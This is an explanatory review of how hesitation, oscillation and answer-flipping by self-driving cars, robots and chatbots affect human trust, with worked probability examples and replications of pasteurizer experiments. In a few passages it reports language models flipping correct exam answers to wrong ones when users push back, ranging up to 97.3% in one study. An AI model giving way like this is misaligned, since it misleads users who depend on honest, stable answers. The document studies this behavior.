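# How hesitant or oscillating AI behavior affects human trust

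## Trust, reliance and the kinds of wavering

Some automated systems visibly waver. They may pause, start and stop again, or give one answer and then another. Research on human trust in automation can help explain how this behavior affects the people who depend on these systems. Much of that research was done on autopilots and industrial plant, before chatbots were in common use.

Barry Brown, who studies how people and self-driving cars interact in traffic, describes a self-driving car at a four-way junction, where drivers have to settle among themselves who arrived first (Stockholm University, *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, 2026). The car stops and waits for a long time. When it finally moves, another car moves too, so it stops again, and the drivers around it cannot tell whether it is going. For an earlier study, "The Halting Problem", Brown and colleagues went through 18 hours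 of footage from 70 YouTube videos of such cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023).

A chatbot may answer an exam question correctly, then switch to a wrong option when the user argues for it. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven leading language models under this kind of pressure and found that the rate at which answers flipped ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%.

In both scenes, a person has seen a possible warning. If the system wavers mostly when it is about to go wrong, it makes sense to trust it less at those moments. But if it wavers just as much when it is right, people who react to the wavering will reject good help. Designers face a related tradeoff, because a system that never appears to waver is more pleasant to use but may give users less information for judging when to trust it.

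### Attitude and behavior

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers still use this definition. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the autopilot on, taking the advice or not checking the output.

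People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior, but something can interfere at each step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, and operators who have little trust in the machine and a lot in themselves tend to take manual control.

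*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is close to the most common definition in management research. Lee and See would call that an intention. They object to defining trust as an intention or an act because its effect then gets mixed up with the effects of workload, self-confidence and everything else that influences behavior. The objection is strong when machines waver, because a driver who takes over after the car's second stop may still trust the car and be responding only to someone honking behind.

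Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

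### When trust fits the system

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They name several ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit a system.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the system and how capable it is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an advice system is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. A user who expects it to be right 75% of the time on every case is correct about the average, but their trust has no resolution. They will waste effort checking answers to easy cases and accept too many answers to hard ones.

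Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person might trust a car's lane-keeping and not its left turns. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's ups and downs from moment to moment; with low temporal specificity, only long-term changes register. Lee and See note that trust responds to a fault with a lag, and that a first-order differential equation describes the lag fairly well. In its simplest form:

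dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is current trust, T* is the level it is heading towards, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly trust catches up. A model of this type, fitted to operators running a simulated plant, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how they relied on the automation. When the lag is long, people respond to what the machine was like a while ago, and their use of it becomes unstable.

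Wavering could especially help with resolution and temporal specificity, because it happens at a particular time and place. If a car's pauses cluster at the junctions it handles badly, an observer can trust it less there and more again a block later. Someone who sees the same pauses and distrusts the car everywhere for a month has reacted to real information but applied it too widely and for too long.

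### What a pause is evidence of

Lee and See also name three kinds of information on which trust rests. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is serving that intention. Lee and See point out that a machine has no intentions of its own but carries those of its designers.

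In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across a large part of the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood still in the streets. One passenger waited several minutes, phoned customer support, then got out and walked. The passenger had seen only a little of the car's performance but drew a conclusion about its process, saying, "I believe the Waymo just didn't know what to do," according to The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco's Traffic*.

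Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests piled up, so some cars had to wait for a response. Waymo had set up the checks early on, out of caution, so by this account many of the pauses were deliberate checks prolonged by a backlog. Nothing published establishes which explanation fits that one passenger's car, and both would have looked the same from the back seat.

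People do infer one basis of trust from another in this way, and Lee and See think appropriate trust depends partly on whether the system's design makes it easy to draw those inferences correctly. They also say that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Wavering first reduces predictability, which they count under performance, and there is experimental evidence that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one.

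In its post, Waymo also says that consistent behavior over time builds trust, and it announces an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update would probably raise trust. Whether it would make trust more appropriate depends on whether the cars had been pausing at the junctions where they were most likely to make a mistake, which the post does not address.

### Kinds of wavering

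Wavering covers several behaviors that people, and sometimes researchers, treat as one. Hesitation is a pause, a delay or a slowed start, as with the taxi at the dark signal or a robot arm that halts before it grasps. Oscillation is repeated switching between actions or classifications, as when a car goes, stops and goes again. An answer flip is a change in a model's answer when the question is repeated or the answer is challenged.

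Hedged wording is a little different, because the answer stays the same and only its phrasing signals doubt. Lee and See cite work in which computers that told people they "should definitely" do something appealed to dominant users, while submissive users preferred "perhaps you should". A hedge can therefore please or annoy someone without helping them spot a bad answer.

All of these differ from error, which is a mismatch between what a system does and what it ought to do. Wavering is a mismatch, or a delay, between one moment's behavior and the next, so a system can be steady and still wrong. *Who Flips?* tested its models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that strong models now mostly get right, partly to separate correctness from stability.

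It can be hard for a bystander to tell whether a car is wavering or carrying out a firm but bad decision. After a software release in August 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A bystander might well have taken this for the same stop-start uncertainty as at the junction. But according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus, and gave clearing the way priority over standing still. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles; Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

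Wavering also differs from justified revision, in which new information that bears on the question arrives between the first output and the second. A car that brakes a second time because a cyclist has come into view is making a justified revision, as is a chatbot that changes its answer after the user pastes in a document that contradicts it. Applying this distinction to chatbots takes some care, because users' challenges vary widely in how much information they contain. "Are you sure?" contains almost none, although people do tend to challenge answers they have some reason to doubt. Naming a different answer adds a candidate, and an argument adds reasons, good or bad. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that earlier studies of chatbots giving way to their users usually combined the user's disagreement with the alternative answer the user supplied, and it separates the two experimentally.

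The system can also flip from a wrong answer to a right one, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell this from a flip the other way. Wavering would help such a user if it were diagnostic, meaning more frequent when the system is wrong than when it is right. How much more frequent it has to be before a person should override the system can be calculated, and depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

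### Two different findings

"Trust fell" and "trust became less appropriate" sound alike, and a study can show the first without any evidence on the second.

Questionnaires are cheap and can show directly that trust, as an attitude, fell, but they predict behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variance.

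In a car, researchers can measure reliance by counting how often drivers intervene. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with users of Tesla's FSD Beta, software that drives under the driver's supervision. Several complained about "creeping", when the car edges slowly into a junction that is plainly clear. One would tap the accelerator until the car went. Another overrode it to avoid missing a gap and confusing everyone else. These interventions are brief drops in reliance, and they could come from impatience or embarrassment as easily as from doubt about safety.

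Researchers usually measure reliance on advice by the agreement fraction (how often the person's decision matches the advice) and the switch fraction (how often the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice). When answers are numbers, they can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was good.

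To find out whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher needs the right answer, and preferably the person's own answer from before they saw the advice. Two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full, use both:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share where the person changed to the right answer.
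- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share where the person kept to the right answer.

A person who scores 1 on both has taken every good correction and refused every bad one. The ratios leave out cases where the person and the advice were both right or both wrong from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows that this matters because the older way of counting treats someone who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong as having over-relied, even though the advice may have changed nothing.

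In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, only the advice is right in 50 and only the person is right in the other 50. The system then begins to waver.

| | Right advice followed (of 50) | Wrong advice followed (of 50) | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60 |
| After, if people drop good advice | 20 | 30 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
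| After, if people drop bad advice | 40 | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |

The switch fraction falls by 20 points in both cases, and scores on a trust questionnaire might well fall equally in both too. But the wavering has done harm in one case and worked as a warning in the other, where restoring the old level of trust would make things worse.

Experiments show that one ratio can improve while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice than feature-based explanations did, but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation did. A single score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants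 overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise such a score.

These measures have limits for studying wavering. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and most measured reliance at single decisions instead of over time. Twenty also used a two-step design in which the person answered before seeing the advice. That design works reasonably well for a chatbot, but a passenger in a car gives no first answer, and there is often no agreement on whether the car should have stopped. Ratings and interventions can still show that passengers trusted a hesitant car less, but to show that their trust became less appropriate, someone has to review the drive and judge whether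 each stop was warranted.

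## Why systems waver and when wavering signals error

A self-driving car's software decides several times a second whether to cross a junction, using fresh sensor data each time, and its decision can change from one moment to the next. Much visible wavering starts this way. A robot may also stop because none of its possible routes passes a safety check, and a chatbot's answers vary partly because the software is designed to pick words with some randomness. The cause matters to anyone watching because some kinds of wavering are much better signs of a mistake than others.

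### Noise near a threshold

Suppose a car is programmed to cross traffic whenever it estimates the gap at more than six seconds. The true gap is 6.1 seconds, but the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of half a second. One update gives 6.4 seconds and the car starts, then the next gives 5.8 and it brakes, although nothing on the road has changed. If the true gap were ten seconds, errors of the same size would not change the decision.

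The rate of switching depends on a single number. Let p be the probability that an update favors going, and assume for now that each update's error is independent of the last. Two consecutive choices differ if the car goes and then stops, which has probability p(1 − p), or stops and then goes, which has probability (1 − p)p. Adding the two gives:

P(switch) = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that the software reverses its choice at any update is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.9 and about 0.02 when p is 0.99. At ten updates a second, it would reverse five times a second at p = 0.5 and about once every five seconds at p = 0.99. If the errors follow a bell curve, p reaches 0.9 at a true gap of about 6.6 seconds and 0.99 at about 7.2. Switching therefore happens mostly in a narrow band around the threshold, which is why a car can cross fifty junctions smoothly and waver at the next.

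The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a system that chooses the wrong action 99% of the time is as steady as one that chooses the right action 99% of the time. Frequent switching is a sign that a system is close to its threshold, but that threshold may be in the wrong place.

Real errors are rarely independent. A van that hides half the road in one camera frame will hide it in the next frame too. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive choices, the formula becomes:

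P(switch) = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

With p at 0.5 and ρ at 0.9, the switching rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The software still picks each action half the time, but it keeps to one choice for an average of two seconds instead of a fifth of a second. Someone who watched for a second would probably see a steady car. Correlated noise also makes mistakes last longer, and averaging over several frames removes less of the noise.

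The correlation can also be negative when the system's own movement changes the scene. At the four-way junction Brown described, each choice made the opposite choice more likely. In that situation, a system can switch more often than it would if a coin toss decided each choice.

Threshold noise is common in object detectors, the programs that find cars and people in camera images. A detector usually reports an object only if its confidence score is high enough. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a system for running detectors on small devices, describes how a still-visible object can score well in one frame and fall below the threshold in the next because of blur, a change in lighting or something passing in front. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measured detectors' frame-to-frame consistency on real video at 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the dataset. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy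 fluctuating* (2022), detections varied noticeably between consecutive frames in which the true number of objects hardly changed, and lightweight detectors fluctuated more than heavier ones. Those detectors are now several years old.

### Object classes that change between frames

A detector also has to label what it finds, and it normally reports the class with the highest score. When "cyclist" and "pedestrian" score almost the same, a little noise is enough to switch the label. The switch can change how a car drives, because its software may predict that a cyclist will continue along the lane and that a pedestrian might step across it. The car could then brake, release the brakes and brake again for an object whose motion hasn't changed.

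*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes automatic checks for this sort of inconsistency. One check looked for vehicles that appeared in traffic video, vanished and reappeared. The researchers examined 50 of its alerts by hand and found a detector error in 96% of them; the rest came from mistakes in matching objects between frames. Another check flagged a heart-rhythm classifier when it switched from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds, and all 50 alerts they sampled involved an error. They also note that similar errors contributed to the fatal 2018 self-driving crash in Tempe, Arizona.

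Such high figures are possible because the real world doesn't change that fast. A car cannot leave the street for a thirtieth of a second, so if a detector finds it, loses it and finds it again, at least one of those outputs must be wrong. Some of the errors that the video checks caught had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. But the researchers checked only alerts, so their percentages leave out every steady error, such as a parked car that the detector never finds.

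### Replanning between near-equal routes

Noise can also tip the choice between two good plans. *SanD-Planner* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a route planner for a four-legged robot. About ten times a second, the planner generates 16 candidate routes, scores them for clearance and length, and starts on the best one. In front of a pillar, routes to the left and right score almost the same. When the planner ignored its previous choice, it alternated between the two sides, and in simulation the robot steered back and forth until it hit the pillar. Giving the planner the direction of its previous route raised the success rate in two cluttered scenes from 86% to 93%.

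*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in driving software that repeatedly picks the highest-scoring path using only the current camera images. Successive paths may not fit together, so the car's direction can shift or oscillate. Unstable detections worsen the problem because an object that the software detects only intermittently changes the scores of nearby paths.

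Wavering can be dangerous even when each option is safe. In one case, a robot could have safely passed a pillar on either side, but it crashed because it kept switching between the two routes. An overseer who sees a robot swing from side to side therefore has good reason to step in, even if each plan would have looked safe on its own.

### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes unnecessary maneuvers. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes this definition.

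A robot moving among people usually wavers because its planner first predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. If a walker's sideways speed is uncertain by 0.3 meters per second, their position five seconds from now is uncertain by 1.5 meters, and to have a 95% chance of missing them, the robot has to avoid a strip about six meters wide. The strips for three or four people are enough to fill a corridor. The robot stops until somebody walks past and a path opens, then sets off until the next person blocks it. According to *Frozone* (2020), a robot in this state may halt or oscillate indefinitely.

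People walking near a robot make room for it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending a robot six meters through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 completed runs. A planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed once there were more than 0.55 people per square meter. One that predicted people's movements, but not their cooperation, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modeled people and robot adjusting to each other. At around one person per square meter, that cooperative planner did about as well as a human with a remote control. All the planners used the same overhead cameras to track people, so better tracking can't explain the difference. For safety, an operator had to stay within a few meters of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

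A robot can freeze even when only one person is nearby. Sun and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that creeps across an intersection, much like the creeping that Tesla drivers complained about. They also simulate a robot and one pedestrian approaching a doorway wide enough for both. The robot's software predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight down the middle, so it plans an unnecessary detour. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows that one wrong assumption about people can be enough to cause the problem.

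A frozen robot decides to "stop" at nearly every update, so the switching formula would count it as very steady. Its hesitation is poor evidence that it is about to hit someone, but much better evidence that it will be slow and awkward around people, which matters even to a user who only wants to know whether it will arrive on time.

### Chance in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

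A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never vary, but commercial services still give varying answers. The main reason, according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes from the same article, is that server load keeps changing. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ. This is another example of threshold noise, caused here by other users' traffic.

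Answers from fresh conversations are nearly independent, as the switching formula assumes. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the chance of disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For example, if three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two runs will disagree 54% of the time.

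The formula doesn't cover cases where a user objects to an answer in the same conversation. The model's first answer and the user's objection become part of the input for the second answer, so the probabilities change. The flip rates in *Who Flips?* therefore can't be explained by sampling alone.

### When to override

Suppose a system gives advice on 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. It wavers on 40% of the cases it gets wrong and 10% of the cases it gets right. Working alone, the person using it would be right 80% of the time, both in the cases where the system wavers and in those where it doesn't.

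| | System right | System wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System wavers | 90 | 40 | 130 | 69% |
| System is steady | 810 | 60 | 870 | 93% |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

When the system wavers, the person is more accurate, at 80% against 69%, but the system is more accurate when it is steady. Someone who overrides it only when it wavers will get 810 steady cases and 104 of the 130 wavering ones right, or 91.4% of all cases. Always relying on the system gives 90%, and never relying on it gives 80%. Watching for wavering helps only slightly because the system makes 60 of its 100 errors without wavering.

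Now suppose the system wavers in 10% of cases, at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. It is then right in 90% of the wavering cases, as in all other cases. If the user overrides it whenever it wavers, accuracy in those cases falls from 90% to 80%, and overall accuracy falls to 89%, below the 90% the user would get by ignoring the wavering.

The point at which overriding starts to pay is easiest to find with odds. A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. When it wavers, a rational user divides those odds by the ratio of the two wavering rates, which is 40% / 10% = 4 in the first version of the example. That leaves 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The person's own odds are 4 to 1. To bring the system's odds below the person's, wavering has to be more than 9/4 = 2.25 times as common in wrong cases as in right ones. In general, overriding improves accuracy when:

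w / r > [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − h) / h]

Here w and r are the wavering rates in wrong and right cases, a is the system's overall accuracy and h is the person's accuracy. The more accurate the system, the larger w / r must be to justify intervening when it wavers. For a system that is right 99% of the time, w / r would have to be almost 25. With a ratio of 4, such a system is still right 96% of the time when it wavers, so the same person should not intervene. As systems improve, people may need to stop treating wavering as a reason to intervene, even where that used to be sensible.

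The example also assumes that the wavering cases are no harder for the person than the others. Often they will be harder. For example, low sun that interferes with a camera can also dazzle a driver. If the person's accuracy in those cases falls below 69%, overriding the system leads to more errors.

Costs move the point too. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, and on the road they plainly aren't. If s is the chance that the system is right in the case at hand, the person should override when:

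(1 − s) × (cost of a system error) > (1 − h) × (cost of a human error)

In the wavering cases above, the system is wrong 31% of the time and the person 20%. Overriding the system is therefore the better choice unless the person's mistakes are more than about one and a half times as harmful as the system's. They could be, for example if a sudden grab at the steering wheel causes a worse crash than the one the driver feared.

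Often, though, the person can choose an action that does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking on a clear road, the driver should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above about 1%. When a car's system wavers, the chance may well be that high even if the system is usually right. And if the system were wrong in 7% of the cases where it *steadily* reported a clear road, the driver would have to keep watching all the time, whether or not it wavered.

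### What makes wavering diagnostic

Wavering signals error if the system wavers more often when it is wrong (w) than when it is right (r). The causes above suggest that this may not hold, because the system may waver often when it is right or hold steady when it is wrong.

A robot that freezes near every group of pedestrians wavers constantly, even though it isn't about to hit anyone. A robot can also hesitate harmlessly between two good routes, provided it commits in time. But if a model gives two conflicting answers to a factual question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

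Consistent errors are the bigger problem for language models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They posed each question in several altered forms, for instance with the options shuffled or irrelevant text added, and scored how well the answers agreed. Answers were inconsistent in 801 of 2,014 wrong cases (40%) and in 1,577 of 21,156 right ones (7%). The models were therefore right in 66% of inconsistent cases and 94% of consistent ones, very close to the worked example.

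The other 60% of the errors were consistent, and in more than three-quarters of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so asking again would not have exposed them. The inconsistency in the remaining 40% would have warned only users who asked more than once.

Self-agreement can be a much weaker signal of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. Self-agreement still predicted correctness across all models and tests, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding suggests that a model may repeat an answer because of a memorized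 shortcut or a bias toward a particular option, such as B. The newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better, but on easier questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

Hard questions make agents both vary their approach from run to run and get more answers wrong, so difficulty explains part of the link between inconsistency and error. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four language-model agents ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through documents. The agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different routes to an answer, but 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Among easy questions, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 points for three of the agents and disappeared for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

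Users who can't tell which questions are hard still learn something from the wavering. It is less informative for users who can already see that a question is hard, and they may well be bad at it too, which weakens the case for overriding. Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. This raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the agents but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. It hardly helped for Gemini 3 Pro.

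Robots, too, can fail erratically or steadily. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built an alarm that goes off when a robot's successive plans differ too much. With a real robot pushing a chair, it caught 8 of 10 failed runs and gave a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. In simulated tests where the robot tended to fail steadily, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place, it caught only 44% of the failures.

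Disagreement between plans can also give early warning, though not a very reliable one. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several alarms using only the first quarter of each run. One based on plan disagreement alone ranked a failed run above a successful one 62% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These alarms use the robot's planned movements, but a bystander sees only the movements it makes.

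The table shows results on the same scale as the worked example for the studies where this is possible. The figures for Ding are calculated from rounded percentages and count agreement below 80% as wavering.

| | Wavers when wrong | Wavers when right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, first version | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Worked example, second version | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, finance questions | 40% | 7% | 5.3 |
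| Ding, GPT-4.1 on science questions | about 29% | about 17% | about 1.7 |
| Agia and colleagues, robot pushing a chair (20 runs) | 80% | 10% | 8 |

How often hesitation precedes an error depends on the system and the task, so a user can't assume the rate is the same from one chatbot or robot to the next. The rate is also hard to learn from experience, because a passenger may remember the pause before a bad turn and forget twenty before good ones.

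### Distrusting one case or the whole system

In the first version of the worked example, a user should trust the system less when it wavers and keep relying on it otherwise. A user who stops using it gets 114 more cases wrong per thousand than one who overrides it only when it wavers. All of those extra mistakes are in steady cases, where the system is right 93% of the time and the person 80%. The better wavering predicts error, the more a user should trust the system when it doesn't waver. In Lee and See's terms, trust should have high resolution and high temporal specificity.

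Some loss of general trust is still reasonable, because most users don't know how accurate a system is. A user might think it equally likely that a system is right 90% of the time or only 60%. With the wavering rates from the first version of the example, the better system would waver in 13% of cases and the worse one in 22%. After seeing the system waver once, the user should lower the chance that it is the better one from 50% to 37%. About five steady cases in a row would undo that drop.

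A lasting change in how often a system wavers is stronger evidence of error. If a self-driving car used to hesitate at 13% of junctions and now hesitates at 22%, a sensor or a software update may be faulty, and the decisions the car makes without hesitating may have become less reliable too.

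## Experiments on unpredictable errors and trust in automation

In the worked example, a rational user loses a little trust when a system wavers and regains it over the next few steady cases. In the 1980s, psychologists began testing how people's trust actually changes by having volunteers run a simulated dairy. Their experiments are a main source of the claim that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. Later researchers repeated the work and confirmed only part of it.

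### The pasteurizer

In the simulation, a pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 °C counts as pasteurized. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the heater by hand, but can either enter the pump's flow rate or let an automatic controller choose it. Lee and See call a simplified system like this a microworld. Researchers can introduce a fault at a chosen moment, then immediately ask the operator how much they trust the pump.

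In an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray examined whether the type of error matters. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, missed it by a constant proportion or missed it by a random amount. The gauge showing the flow was accurate, wrong by a constant proportion or randomly wrong, which made nine versions of the plant. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), the six operators,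 all male engineering students, trusted the exact pump most, the pump with the constant error less and the pump with the random error least. Their trust in the gauges followed the same order.

Lee and See base the claim about small unpredictable faults on this experiment and a later one by Moray and colleagues. They reason that operators can learn to control a plant with a systematic fault. If an operator wants 20 liters a second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much, requesting 18.2 liters a second corrects the error every time. If the error is random instead, with a standard deviation of 2%, a request for 20 usually delivers between 19.2 and 20.8, and no other request will do better. Lee and See also cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

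The experiment did not test wavering directly, because a pump that misses its target by a random amount is erratic but doesn't stop halfway or reverse a decision. The random gauge comes closer, because its readings scattered around the true flow even when the pump was working perfectly, and the operator saw unsteadiness that did not come from the pump. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so a harmless hesitation could plausibly reduce trust too.

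### What the replications found

Jieun Lee rebuilt the pasteurizer and ran the experiment twice in Japan, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. Some participants crashed the plant by letting the vat run empty. Excluding their data left nine people in the first replication and ten in the second. The constant errors were 10%, and the random errors had a standard deviation of 2%. The table shows overall trust in the pump on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated from the averages for the nine versions of the plant.

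| | No error | Constant error | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replication, gauge | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Second replication, gauge | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| First replication, pump | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Second replication, pump | 81 | 76 | 81 |

Both replications reproduced the original order for the gauge but not for the pump. The difference between the accurate and random gauges was statistically significant each time. Random errors in the pump's flow barely reduced trust, and the drop of four to six points with constant errors was not significant. With so few participants, though, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect.

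The size of the errors may explain part of this. The constant pump error reduced production more than the random error did. Operators pasteurized about 91% of the milk with the constant error and 95% with the random error in the first replication, and 84% and 89% in the second. A constant error is easier to handle only if operators notice it and work out the correction, and they evidently hadn't fully compensated for this one. Lee suggests that participants in the second replication made little effort to understand the plant, perhaps because their target score was only 80%.

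In the original experiments, Muir and Moray also found that operators' trust in the pump grew from one run to the next if the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not if the error was random. This looked like another sign of such learning. In Jieun Lee's first replication, however, trust grew with both the exact pump and the one with random errors. This is a second reason to doubt that random errors in a machine's actions are always especially harmful to trust.

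The gauge also affected how people judged the pump. When Lee asked participants in the second replication to rate their trust in the pump to respond accurately, the average was 81 with an accurate gauge and 69 with a random one, although the pump responded no worse. Operators who can't rely on a gauge have some reason to be cautious about what it measures, but some of the participants' distrust was misdirected at the pump.

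In the replications, trust dropped by eight or nine points, but use of the automatic pump changed little. Operators left it on for 65% of the time with an accurate gauge and 63% with a random one in the first replication, and for 30% and 26% in the second. Muir and Moray, by contrast, had found a high correlation between trust and use.

### The order in which trust develops

Muir expected people to judge a machine first on predictability (whether its actions are consistent), then on dependability (whether they can count on it) and finally on faith (whether it will cope with situations they haven't yet seen). In their pasteurizer study, Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Ratings of faith best predicted overall trust early on, then ratings of dependability did, and then ratings of predictability.

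In Jieun Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. In the second, faith was the best predictor at the end of training, and dependability was at every other stage. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in two experiments that dependability came first, and predictability and faith later (*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*). Jieun Lee's second replication draws partly on their work, so its results are not independent of theirs.

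FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Lee and colleagues as failed. That label is not a judgment on the whole 1996 study. The order of development comes from a separate analysis of which of three ratings best predicts a fourth at a given stage, and it could be wrong even if people do distrust random errors more than constant ones. The evidence against the claim that people distrust random errors more is the pump results in the table.

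None of these experiments supported Muir's expectation that predictability matters most to trust at the start. If it did, wavering would probably do the most harm in the first few minutes. Early failures can still have lasting effects for other reasons. Lee and See report that people's trust and reliance stayed lower when a system was unreliable at first and then improved.

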